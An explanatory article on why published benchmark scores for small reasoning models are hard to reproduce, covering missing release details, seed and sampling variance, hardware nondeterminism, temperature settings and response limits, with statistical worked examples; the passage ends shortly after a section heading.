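# Reproducing published baselines for reasoning models: missing details, changing scores and unreported costs

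## What a published baseline consists of

A baseline is a model or method that researchers compare with a new one. In work on reasoning models, which are language models that write out their reasoning at length before answering, the comparison is usually a table with a score for each model on each test. Some of the models in the table come from the group that wrote the paper. The others are third-party baselines, which other groups built, so the table depends on what those groups published. They may have released the finished model and everything needed to rebuild it, or only a description and a score.

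Most public research on reproducing such numbers concerns small models, with roughly 1.5 to 8 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers, also called weights). A university group can afford to run these models and often to train them.

### Two ways to train a reasoning model

Reinforcement learning (RL) for reasoning needs questions whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known result. Many later groups built on the recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI. At each training step, the model received 32 questions and wrote 16 responses to each, which differed because the model picks each word partly at random. A rule-based program then rewarded responses for correct final answers and, separately, for keeping the working and the answer inside the required tags.

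The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), turns those rewards into a comparison within the group of 16:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, and $A_i$, its "advantage", measures how far that reward is above or below the group's average. Suppose that 4 of the 16 responses are correct, that a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and that the tags don't affect the reward. Each correct response then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm changes the weights so that responses with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It also limits how much one response can contribute to a single update and penalises the model for moving far from an earlier copy of itself. If all 16 responses are right,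 or all 16 wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero in this way, with RL alone, and its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on questions with worked solutions, adjusting its weights so that its word-by-word predictions match the solution text. The solutions often come from a stronger model, and researchers then call the process distillation. *Tina* (Wang, Asilis and colleagues, 2025), a study of low-cost RL training for small models, argues that SFT is only as good as the available demonstrations and can teach shallow imitation. RL lets a model find its own routes to an answer, but the software is complicated and the computing is usually expensive.

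Many baselines combine SFT and RL. DeepSeek-AI used SFT to make DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that other groups then trained further with RL. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) lists 21 openly available reasoning models. Ten were trained with RL, and seven of those started from this distilled model. Papers on such models report a gain over the starting model, so an error in the starting model's score directly affects the reported gain.

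### The tests, and how pass@1 works

The same few tests recur across this literature.

| Test | Questions | Content | Worth of one question |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | American high-school competition problems | 3.3 points |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | The next year's edition | 3.3 points |
| AMC 2023 | 40 | Problems from the American Mathematics Competition | 2.5 points |
| MATH-500 | 500 | Competition problems of mixed difficulty | 0.2 points |
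| GPQA Diamond | 198 | Multiple-choice science questions at PhD level | 0.5 points |

AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The 2025 edition has two tests of 15 problems each, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can grade by exact match, as *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, explains. Researchers use the 2025 tests alongside the 2024 ones because a model that finished training before February 2025 cannot have seen the 2025 questions. The last column matters because two models that differ by three percentage points on AIME differ by a single problem.

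Scores on these tests usually take the form of pass@1, the chance that a single response to a question is correct. To estimate it, a tester has the model answer each question $k$ times and computes

$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i$$

where $p_i$ is 1 if response $i$ is correct and 0 if it is not. The mean of this figure over all the questions is the model's score. DeepSeek-AI used $k = 64$ for AIME and GPQA and $k = 16$ for MATH-500, so one AIME score rests on 1,920 responses. It could have had the model always choose the likeliest next word, which would make repeated answers nearly identical. It decided against this because long responses then fell into repetition more often and scores jumped about from one checkpoint (a saved state of the weights) to the next.

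Other groups report pass@1 from far fewer responses. Wang and colleagues give 43.33% on AIME 2024 for their best model, which is 13 of 30 problems and consistent with one response per question. Hochlehnert and colleagues list values of $k$ from 1 to 64, and they found that repeated single runs of one model on the small tests can differ by more than ten points. Some papers also report the score of a majority vote over several responses, which tends to be higher. DeepSeek-R1-Zero scored 86.7% by majority vote and 77.9% on pass@1.

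These tests are now largely too easy for the strongest models. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) lists MATH-500 among the tests that no longer separate the best models, and notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 publish no score on it. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beyond Benchmarks* how their evaluation platform, MathArena, replaced its competition tests with questions from new research papers. The top score on these harder questions rose from a little under 20% to 80.6% within a year.

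Small models still have room to improve on the old tests. The 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model above scored 23.33% on AIME 2024 and 16.67% on AIME 2025 when Wang and colleagues ran it. Developers of small models therefore still use AIME, as in *Limite 1B* (2026), a November technical report on a one-billion-parameter model. For this reason, the rest of this discussion of baselines is much more about small-scale training methods than about competition between the largest laboratories.

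### What a paper can release, and what to do when it is missing

A team that wants to include another group's model in its table has four options. It can re-test the model by running the released checkpoint on the test under its own setup, retrain the model from the published description, copy the reported score from the original paper, or mark the score as missing with a dash or "N/A". The available options depend on which of seven things the other group released: the weights, training code, configuration, training data, test code, sampled outputs and a record of the compute used.

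The weights are the most important part, because with them anyone can re-test the model even without knowing how it was trained. If a company withholds the weights but sells access through an online interface (an API), others can still re-test the model that way. DeepSeek-AI reports scores for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on many tests, although its table has only dashes for their architecture and size. OpenAI's o1 API was difficult to reach from mainland China, so DeepSeek-AI copied o1's scores from OpenAI's reports and put dashes for several tests, including a Chinese mathematics olympiad. The table lists 79.2% for o1 and 79.8% for DeepSeek-R1 on AIME 2024, but the two companies used separate test setups. Without weights or an API, the only way to get a new score is to retrain the model, which requires a training recipe.

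That recipe consists of the training code, the configuration and the data. An outsider who only wants to re-test needs none of it. The training code runs the loop of sampling, scoring and updating. If it is missing, an outsider can write a new version from the published formulas or adapt a public one, as Wang and colleagues did with OpenR1, Hugging Face's open reproduction of DeepSeek-R1's training.

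The configuration is the list of settings that the code needs, such as the learning rate (how large a change each update makes), the number of responses per question and the longest response allowed in training. Without it, an outsider has to use default values or search for good ones. If the retrained model then does badly, it is hard to tell whether the method or the choice of settings is at fault.

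Missing training data is a worse problem, because training on a substitute problem set still tests the method but produces a different model from the one in the original paper. Wang and colleagues could train counterparts to the STILL-3, DeepScaleR and Open-RS models because the groups behind those models had published their problem sets.

The test code, or test harness, contains the prompt, the sampling settings and the rules for finding the final answer in a long response. An outsider who has the model's weights can re-test it with another harness, but if the new score differs from the reported one, the cause is not obvious. For MiniMath-R1-1.5B, one of the 21 models in their list, Hochlehnert and colleagues could identify the harness but not the temperature and top-p (the two settings that control how randomly the model picks words), the response limit or the number of runs.

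Sampled outputs are the responses the model wrote during the test. They let an outsider grade the baseline again without running the model. *Limite 1B* grades each response under several rules, from a strict one that accepts only a properly boxed final answer to a permissive one that accepts the right value anywhere in the text. A reader with a baseline's saved responses could apply any of those rules to them. If a group published only the score, an outsider has to either trust the original grading or generate new responses, which requires the weights or an API.

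Compute differs from the other parts of a baseline because the cost of training can't be determined from the finished model. An outsider can retrain the model, but this gives only the cost of the retraining. They can estimate the original cost if the paper reports the hardware and hours, and otherwise it remains unknown. Wang and colleagues made a full release, with code, logs, evaluation scripts and checkpoints, and gave the cost of each experiment at about a dollar per hour of graphics-processor time. Reproducing their best checkpoint costs $9, and reproducing everything in the paper costs $526. Such a release is unusual. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined 40 reports on open-weight language models and found that 12 gave the compute and two described the data mixture fully enough to rebuild it.

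The four options also differ in price and in what the resulting score measures. Re-testing is cheap for small models. Wang and colleagues spent about $6 running six baselines through six tests, which gave them scores for the original models under shared conditions. Retraining cost them up to $84 a run before any testing, even with low-rank adaptation, a shortcut that trains only a small number of added parameters. Retraining also produces a new model, so the score is not a measurement of the original.

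Copying a published score costs nothing, and developers know best how to run their own model. An outsider can easily get a worse result than the model is capable of, so Dekoninck and colleagues reproduce a developer's own result, where possible, before they publish theirs. But when a table mixes copied and fresh scores, a difference between two rows may come from the models, the test procedures or both, as Türkoğlu points out. He accepts that copying is sometimes the only choice and asks authors to mark the scores they copied, as the table in *Limite 1B* does. Leaving a cell empty avoids introducing a wrong number, but it removes a competitor from the comparison, and a reader may mistake the blank for a poor result.

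### Earlier warnings

Researchers ran into these problems before reasoning models existed. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots ten times with identical settings, changing only the seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the group averages differed by a statistically significant margin. Three public implementations of one algorithm, run with the same settings on the same simulated running task, ended with average rewards of 1,939, 834 and 205. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) gave three language-model designs equal parameter budgets and the same automatic search for good settings. The oldest design, the LSTM of 1997, beat both newer ones on two of three datasets, contrary to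 the published claims. On one of those two, it reached a perplexity (an error measure, lower being better) of 58.3, where an earlier paper had reported 78.4 for an LSTM of the same size. Melis and colleagues thought the most likely explanation for the LSTM's larger improvement was that the inventors of one rival design had already tuned their own model more thoroughly.

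## Variation when every setting stays the same

A group can download a model's weights, use the original prompt and sampling settings, and still get a different score from the one in the paper. Most of the difference usually comes from random sampling of the model's output. Hardware arithmetic also varies slightly, and retraining the model adds more randomness.

### Chance in a single run

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The evaluation seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, determines the picks. With a different seed, the model works through the problem differently and may make a mistake it avoided before or catch one it missed.

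For each question $i$, then, the model has some probability $p_i$ of writing a correct response. In one run through a test of $n$ questions it either solves question $i$ or doesn't, and the variance of that result is $p_i(1-p_i)$. This is largest when $p_i$ is one half and zero when the model always or never succeeds. The score is the average of the $n$ results. Success on one question does not affect success on another, so the variances add up:

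$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)$$

Write $\bar p$ for the mean of the probabilities and $\text{Var}(p_i)$ for how much they differ from question to question. The mean of $p_i^2$ equals $\bar p^2 + \text{Var}(p_i)$, and substituting this gives

$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{\bar p(1-\bar p) - \text{Var}(p_i)}{n}$$

If the model had the same chance of solving every question, $\text{Var}(p_i)$ would be zero and the formula would reduce to the binomial formula for repeated tosses of a weighted coin. $\text{Var}(p_i)$ would equal $\bar p(1-\bar p)$ if the model always solved some questions and never solved the rest, and every run would then give the same score.

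DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the starting model for many RL papers, is a good example. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran it ten times on AIME 2024. It averaged 28.7%, with a standard deviation (SD, the typical distance of one run from the average) of 4.8 points. With $\bar p = 0.287$ and $n = 30$, the binomial formula gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.287 \times 0.713}{30}} \approx 0.083$$

or 8.3 points. To bring this down to 4.8, $\text{Var}(p_i)$ has to be about 0.135, around two thirds of the largest value it could have. The questions must therefore be very unequal, with some that the model nearly always solves and others that it almost never does. Imagine a test with 5 questions that a model always solves, 17 that it never solves and 8 that it solves half the time. Its average would be 30% and its SD 4.7 points, and all the variation would come from those eight questions.

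Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the SD. The 95% interval around 4.8 is about 3.3 to 8.8 points, which just includes the binomial figure. But the same table has nine other models trained with RL from the same starting model, and each one's SD is also below its binomial figure, so the gap is probably real.

### The 20-seed experiment

Hochlehnert and colleagues also tested the effect of the seed alone. They ran nine models, six with 1.5 billion parameters and three with 7 billion, 20 times each on AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and MATH-500. The graphics processor, software, temperature (0.8), top-p (0.9) and response limit (32,768 tokens) stayed the same.

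Their text gives standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds, but the SDs are smaller in their main results table, which covers more models with ten runs each on AIME. On AIME 2024, 24 of its 33 models have an SD between 3 and 7 points, and the largest is 8.9. The main table also used different settings, with temperature and top-p tuned for each model, but these can't explain an SD of 15. On 30 questions the formula above never gives more than 9.1 points, its value for a model with an even chance on every question. The 15 points make more sense as the gap between a model's best and worst runs. With an SD of 4.8, the best and worst of 20 runs would typically be about 18 points apart. The range of 3 to 7 points is therefore the better guide to how far off a single AIME score can be.

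Scores vary much less on longer tests. On the 500 questions of MATH-500, the distilled model's scores had an SD of 0.3 points over three runs, and the formula gives a maximum of 1.6.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Averaging $k$ independent runs divides the variance by $k$. Hochlehnert and colleagues plotted the spread of the average for one to ten runs on AIME 2024 and found it extreme for one run, still large for two and much smaller by ten. They recommend running at least ten seeds on small tests and reporting the mean and SD. For the distilled model, the average of ten runs has an SD of about 1.5 points.

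Whether ten runs are enough depends on the size of the difference that a paper wants to show. For two models whose single runs have the same SD $\sigma$, the number of runs each model needs is roughly

$$k \approx 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

where $\Delta$ is the true difference between them. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so that two equal models would appear to differ in one comparison out of 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so that the comparison finds a real difference of size $\Delta$ four times out of five. With $\sigma = 4.8$ and $\Delta = 3$, the formula gives about 40 runs per model.

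| True difference | Runs per model, for an SD of 4.8 points |
|---|---|
| 10 points | about 4 |
| 6 points | about 10 |
| 3 points | about 40 |
| 2 points | about 90 |
| 1 point | about 360 |

If a paper runs each model only once, the true gap between two models has to be about 19 points to show up reliably. Ten runs per model can show a gain of six points but will usually miss a gain of three. With 64 responses per question, the number DeepSeek-AI used, a gap of about 2.4 points is enough.

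### Thirty questions are also a sample

More runs give a more exact answer to how well a model does on these particular 30 questions. They don't help with how well it would do on 30 others that the examiners could have set instead. If the 30 are a random draw from a large pool of similar problems, the luck of the draw adds an uncertainty of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(p_i)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.135}{30}} \approx 0.067$$

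or 6.7 points, however many runs there are. Added to the 4.8 points of run-to-run noise (as variances, so by squaring and taking the root), it gives 8.3 points, which is the binomial figure again. The binomial formula overstates how much a score changes between runs, but it is right for the total uncertainty of a single run as a measure of skill at problems of this type. Ten runs reduce that total from 8.3 points to 6.9, and 64 runs only to about 6.7.

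The distilled model averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024 and 22.3% on AIME 2025. Its scores on two random sets of 30 questions would often differ by that much, so the drop alone is weak evidence that the 2025 problems are harder or that the model had seen the 2024 ones.

This affects comparisons between two models on the same test less, because a question that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other, so part of the luck cancels out. How much cancels out depends on both models' results on each question, which few papers publish. Using more questions reduces the problem directly.

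### Training seeds

The variation described above concerns a finished model, but comparisons of training methods also depend on chance during training. The training seed determines the order of the examples and, in many setups, the initial values of any parameters added for training. In RL, it also affects the responses that the model writes and learns from. A different seed produces different weights, as Henderson and colleagues found with simulated robots in 2017.

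Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *SD-Search*, studied models that answer factual questions by searching Wikipedia. They trained three such models from Qwen2.5-3B, each with five seeds, and scored them on seven tests. Their large tests allow a check that AIME does not. The variance formula sets a ceiling on the noise that can come from writing the answers, and any variation above it must come from differences between the trained models. For their own method, SD-Search, the comparison looks like this, with the ceiling calculated from the binomial formula:

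| Test | Questions | Most that answer noise can add (SD, points) | SD across five training seeds (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | 125 | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| MuSiQue | 2,417 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| NQ | 3,610 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| HotpotQA | 7,405 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| TriviaQA | 11,313 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 2Wiki | 12,576 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| PopQA | 14,267 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

On Bamboogle, answer noise could account for all the variation between runs. On 2Wiki, the SD is more than three times what answer noise could produce, a gap too large to explain by having only five runs. In this setup, retraining moves a score by about a point even when the test is large enough to make answer noise almost vanish, and a bigger test would not remove that variation.

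Some of the gaps that Ma and colleagues report are well over a point. Averaged over the seven tests, SD-Search scored 42.8% and AutoRefine, an earlier RL method, scored 40.4%. Each had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and SD-Search was ahead on every seed. Thinker, a supervised method that learns from the output of a much larger model, scored 42.9%, and its results overlap with those of SD-Search. Its standard deviation was slightly lower, at 0.7 points. Ma and colleagues take this as typical of supervised training, but five seeds are too few to distinguish 0.7 from 0.8.

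The effect of the training seed is harder to see on mathematics tests. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) examined a method that trains a model to match the word-by-word predictions of a frozen copy of itself that has also seen the solution. They used four competitions of 30 questions each, with eight responses per question, so each score is based on 960 responses. They repeated some experiments with three evaluation seeds and some with three training seeds. In the retrained rows below, training used 256 randomly chosen token positions in each response.

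| Model | Seed that changed | Seed 42 | Seed 1024 | Seed 65536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, untrained | evaluation | 33.96 | 35.10 | 35.31 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, retrained | training | 35.21 | 34.90 | 36.56 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think, untrained | evaluation | 63.54 | 62.19 | 63.12 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think, retrained | training | 59.06 | 58.54 | 60.00 |

For both models, the untrained model's score varied by 1.35 points between evaluation seeds. With its default settings, the method raised Qwen3-1.7B by the same amount, from 33.96 to 35.31. The untrained model also scored 35.31 with another evaluation seed. Li and colleagues compare all their retrained models with the untrained score at seed 42, the lowest of the three. The retrained run that scored 34.90 therefore counts as an improvement, although the untrained model did better on two of its three runs. The loss of about four points for OLMo-3-7B-Think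 is much better supported, since every retrained run scored below every untrained one.

Retraining changed these scores by 1.5 to 1.7 points, hardly more than having the same model answer the questions again. The training seed may matter little in runs this short (100 steps), or the variation between repeated answers may hide its effect.

A study of fine-tuning models to reason in Greek found a larger training effect. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) used SFT on a Qwen model that has 36 billion parameters but uses only about 4 billion for each token. After weeks of comparing recipes with one training run each, they retrained one recipe with only the seed changed. The three runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on 1,000 Greek questions. The tests used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most likely token, so there was no sampling noise.

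The 7.7-point spread was larger than any effect they had attributed to better data, a better corpus or a different training schedule. They had to drop five conclusions they had already written down. One accuracy effect, a 6.9-point difference between training recipes, survived because it rested on 15 separately trained models.

Two of the runs agree closely and the third scored much lower, so the result looks more like an occasional failure than variation that affects every run. The low-scoring run left out the requested answer line in 41% of its responses, against 10% and 3% for the others, and its score on logic questions fell from about 55% to 36%. Much of the 7.7 points may reflect how the model presented its answers rather than how well it reasoned. Other properties barely changed. All three models reasoned in Greek, with typical lengths of 132, 148 and 152 words.

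Using the same formula as above but with 90% power, Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, would have taken about 11 training runs per recipe, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points about 40. They had the resources for neither. They also note that three runs are too few to estimate the SD precisely. Their estimate is 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. It comes from one recipe on one type of model, so it is not a general figure for training noise, but it shows that a gap of a few points between two single training runs can arise by chance. Their error from having only 1,000 questions was about 3.4 points, which they estimate is roughly half the size of the training variation, and most papers report only this error.

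### Arithmetic inside the hardware

Repeated runs with greedy decoding (temperature zero) should be identical, but in practice they often differ, both through commercial APIs and on a researcher's own machine. Hochlehnert and colleagues list s1.1, a distilled model, at temperature zero with 64 responses per question, which would all be identical on a perfectly repeatable system.

The underlying reason is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. Adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, includes a short program that adds the same eight numbers in many random orders and gets 102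 different totals.

Rounding alone does not explain why the order of addition would change from run to run. For language models, Thinking Machines Lab rejects the popular explanation that a graphics processor (GPU) does many calculations at once and adds up the results in whatever order they finish. Its engineers repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical results every time, and they argue that the same holds for every calculation a model needs to produce a token.

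The batch, the group of requests that a server processes together, does change. When the batch is large, each GPU core can compute whole sums on its own. When it is small, the software may split each sum between several cores to keep them busy, which changes the order of the additions. In one demonstration, a GPU gave different results for the same row of numbers when it multiplied the row alone and when it multiplied it in a batch of 2,048 rows. Batch size depends on how many other requests arrive at the same moment, which the user cannot see or control.

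These differences are usually tiny, and they matter only when two candidate tokens are almost equally likely. But a reasoning model writes thousands of tokens per response, so there are many chances for a near-tie. Once one token differs, the model continues from a different text and may reach a different answer.

Fixing the evaluation seed does not prevent this variation. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a seed controls only the random picks, and that repeatable arithmetic needs software whose results don't depend on the batch. Thinking Machines Lab wrote such software by fixing the order of additions in the three operations that involve long sums. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), a review of reproducible AI systems, this software gave identical outputs in 1,000 repeated runs of Qwen3-8B, with about 61.5% overhead.

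Later work has reduced the overhead of exact repeatability. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models, cut it to about 34%. Another project, LLM-42, lets the server run at full speed, then checks the tokens and goes back to redo any that fail, so the overhead falls mainly on requests that need exact repeatability. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* concludes that exact repeatability for large models is an engineering problem with a known solution.

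*DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking whether a provider runs the model it advertises, notes that the solution makes outputs match only if the model, the software and the type of GPU are all the same. Anyone re-testing another group's model on different hardware therefore still gets different responses. Responses from mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters, can also vary because the choice of parameters can depend on the other requests in the batch.

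Numerical precision also contributes to the variation. Most groups run models with 16-bit numbers, which round more coarsely than 32-bit ones, because they take half the memory. Yuan et al. (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, measured how outputs diverge across precisions, hardware and software, and found that evaluators often neglect precision. Their method, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits but does every calculation in 32, which keeps most of the memory saving and makes the results more stable.

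It is less clear how much any of this changes an average score. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters with different GPUs and memory. Scores on AIME 2024 differed between clusters by up to 8 points for one OpenRS model with 1.5 billion parameters, and by up to 6 for the 7-billion-parameter distilled model. They conclude that hardware measurably affects benchmark accuracy even after averaging over several seeds.

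However, sampling noise can explain a good part of these gaps. The experiments usually used ten runs per model. Given the SDs in the paper's main table, the best and worst of five ten-run averages would differ by about 3 to 6 points even if the clusters had no effect. A gap of 6 points is therefore unremarkable. The 8-point gap is larger than expected, but it is also the largest found among several models.

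If changing the GPU only tips near-ties between tokens in random directions, repeating a seed on the new GPU amounts to another run of the same model, with the same expected score. The expected score would differ only if the change in arithmetic consistently favoured right or wrong answers. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) treats numerical effects as a shift in the model's token probabilities and raises the possibility that this shift affects performance at temperatures above zero. Detecting a three-point difference on AIME would take about 40 runs on each type of GPU.

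## Settings that papers leave out: sampling, prompts and response limits

Chance and hardware change a score even when two groups run a model in the same way, but groups usually run it differently. Each group chooses how randomly the model picks its words, how to phrase the question, how long a response may be and how to find the final answer in it. These choices can change the model's expected score, so averaging over more runs doesn't remove the difference.

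Hochlehnert and colleagues compiled the settings behind the published AIME 2024 scores of 21 open models. Models with identical settings share a row below, and a dash means no value was available.

| Models | Harness | Temperature | Top-p | Response limit | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill (4 sizes) | – | 0.6 | 0.95 | 32,768 | 64 |
| DeepScaleR, FastCuRL | verl | 0.6 | 0.95 | 32,768 | 16 |
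| Open-RS1, RS2, RS3 | lighteval | 0.6 | 0.95 | 32,768 | 32 |
| II-Thought | evalscope | 0.6 | 0.95 | 32,768 | 64 |
| STILL-3 | custom | 0.6 | 0.95 | 32,768 | 5 |
| OpenThinker-32B, Bespoke-Stratos (2 sizes) | evalchemy | 0.7 | 0.8 | 32,768 | 5 |
| s1.1 (2 sizes) | lm-evaluation-harness | 0 | – | 32,768 | 64 |
| LIMO | math-eval-harness | 0 | 1 | 32,768 | 1 |
| LIMR | custom | 0.4 | 0.95 | 3,072 | 4 |
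| Oat-Zero (2 sizes) | custom | 0 | 1 | 3,000 | 1 |
| MiniMath-R1-1.5B | oumi-ai | – | – | – | – |

The seven RL models built on DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model all kept DeepSeek's temperature, top-p and response limit, so their evaluations differ only in harness and number of runs. Evaluation settings vary much more among the other models. A table that puts Oat-Zero's published score beside DeepScaleR's compares one response of at most 3,000 tokens with 16 responses of up to 32,768.

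### Temperature and top-p

At each step the model gives every candidate token a number $z_i$, and the software converts these numbers into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature. A low value concentrates the probability on the most likely tokens, and at zero the software always picks the top one. Top-p then keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least $p$ and discards the rest.

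Suppose four candidates for the next token have probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% at a temperature of 1. At DeepSeek's setting of 0.6, these become about 63%, 27%, 8.5% and 1.4%. A top-p of 0.95 then keeps the first three, and 0.8 keeps the first two. Some groups also set top-k, a fixed number of candidates to keep. Li and colleagues used a top-k of 20 for the Qwen3 models and switched it off for DeepSeek's models.

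Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models at temperatures from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with top-p fixed at 0.9. A model's average score varied by up to 15 points. Higher temperatures gave better peak scores but more variation between runs. In a second sweep, they fixed the temperature at 0.8 and varied top-p from 0 to 1, which changed scores by up to 8 points. Higher top-p values generally gave better scores without adding variation.

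Some of this is noise. With ten runs per setting and a typical SD of 3 to 7 points per run on AIME, the best and worst of 11 averages would differ by about 3 to 7 points even if the setting had no effect. The 15-point gap for temperature is well above that range. The 8-point gap for top-p is only just above it, and is the largest top-p gap among nine models and three tests.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend finding the best temperature and top-p for each model and comparing the models at those values. This is fairer than using one temperature for all of them, but tuning on the test itself favors settings that scored well by chance. If a model's score has a standard deviation of 4.8 points per run and 11 temperatures are tried with ten runs each, the best ten-run mean would be about 2.4 points too high on average, even if temperature made no difference. Tuning on separate problems avoids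 this.

A published temperature may also differ from the one the code uses. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. For one benchmark, CyberMetric, the paper specifies a temperature of 1.0, but the released script in effect used zero. The score of one model, Primus-Merged, differed by 40 points between the two settings, and its answers to 274 of the 500 questions changed from right to wrong or the reverse. Berriche and colleagues saw this gap in only one of the ten models, and they attribute most of it to whether the model kept to the required answer format.

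### Response limits

The response limit is the maximum number of tokens a model may write per response. For a reasoning model, this includes the reasoning, which comes before the answer. If the model reaches the limit before it answers, the software stops it and the response normally scores zero.

For $N$ responses, let $c_j$ be 1 if response $j$ would be correct when allowed to finish and 0 otherwise, and let $\ell_j$ be its full length. The score at limit $L$ is then

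$$S(L) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} c_j \cdot \mathbf{1}[\ell_j \le L]$$

where the last factor is 1 if the response fits within the limit and 0 if it doesn't. In words, $S(L)$ is the share of responses that are correct and finished within $L$ tokens. A higher limit can only raise it, up to the score that the model would get with no limit at all.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) measured the effect of the response limit on Qwen3-8B with GSM8K, a test of 1,319 school-level word problems. Only the limit changed between runs. The model was not in its reasoning mode, so its responses were short.

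| Response limit (tokens) | Accuracy | Truncated responses |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100% |
| 64 | 2.27% | 100% |
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

With a limit of 256 tokens, only 40.8% of the responses finished, yet 51.55% were scored as correct. At least a tenth of all responses were therefore cut off but still scored as correct, probably because the model had already written its answer and was still adding to it. The formula is slightly too strict in such cases, because a response only needs to give its answer before the cut.

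This helps a reasoning model less. Verma also ran Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode with a limit of 256 tokens. The reasoning used all 256 tokens in every response. Accuracy was still 8.4%, presumably because some of the unfinished reasoning contained a number that the grader accepted.

Another book by Verma, *What Broke & Why* (2026), traces many such errors to a limit copied from a setup for ordinary models, where it was high enough. A limit that looks generous can still be far too low for harder problems. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that capping an unmodified Qwen model with 4 billion parameters at 2,048 tokens instead of about 8,000 reduced its average accuracy from 62.4% to 31.9%, with 93.3% of responses hitting the lower cap. Almost no responses finished on AIME and AMC, whereas some MATH-500 problems have solutions short enough to fit.

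### How a limit can reverse a ranking

A tight response limit lowers scores more for models that write at length, so it can change which of two models ranks higher. In a made-up example, Model A reasons at length and is right 60% of the time when it can finish, while Model B is brief and is right 45% of the time. The table splits each model's correct responses by length and adds them up to give its score at each limit.

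| Limit | A: correct responses that newly fit | A: score | B: correct responses that newly fit | B: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 10% | 10% | 25% | 25% |
| 8,192 | 10% | 20% | 15% | 40% |
| 16,384 | 20% | 40% | 5% | 45% |
| 32,768 | 20% | 60% | 0% | 45% |

With a response limit of 8,192 tokens, model B leads by 20 points, and with a limit of 32,768, model A leads by 15. Both measurements are correct, but a paper that reports only one without the limit would mislead its readers.

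Published results show the same reversal on a smaller scale. *ConMax* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on shortened chains of reasoning and compared it with the same model trained on the originals. When only correct answers under 4,000 tokens were counted, the model trained on shortened chains led by about 10 points on average. It also led at limits of 8,000 and 12,000 tokens, but it was slightly behind when all responses were counted.

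Response limits matter for RL papers because training often changes how much a model writes. If a method mainly teaches a model to be brief, a tight limit will make it look as if the method improved reasoning. The same limit will make a method that lengthens responses look worse than it is. For example, the self-distillation method that Li and colleagues studied raised the average response length of three Qwen3 models from 18,013 to 21,250 tokens.

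### What an 8,192-token limit would cut

Without further training, Qwen3-1.7B, 4B and 8B averaged 18,624, 17,769 and 17,647 tokens per response in reasoning mode on the study's four competitions, or 18,013 across the three models. Li and colleagues allowed up to 38,912 tokens per response.

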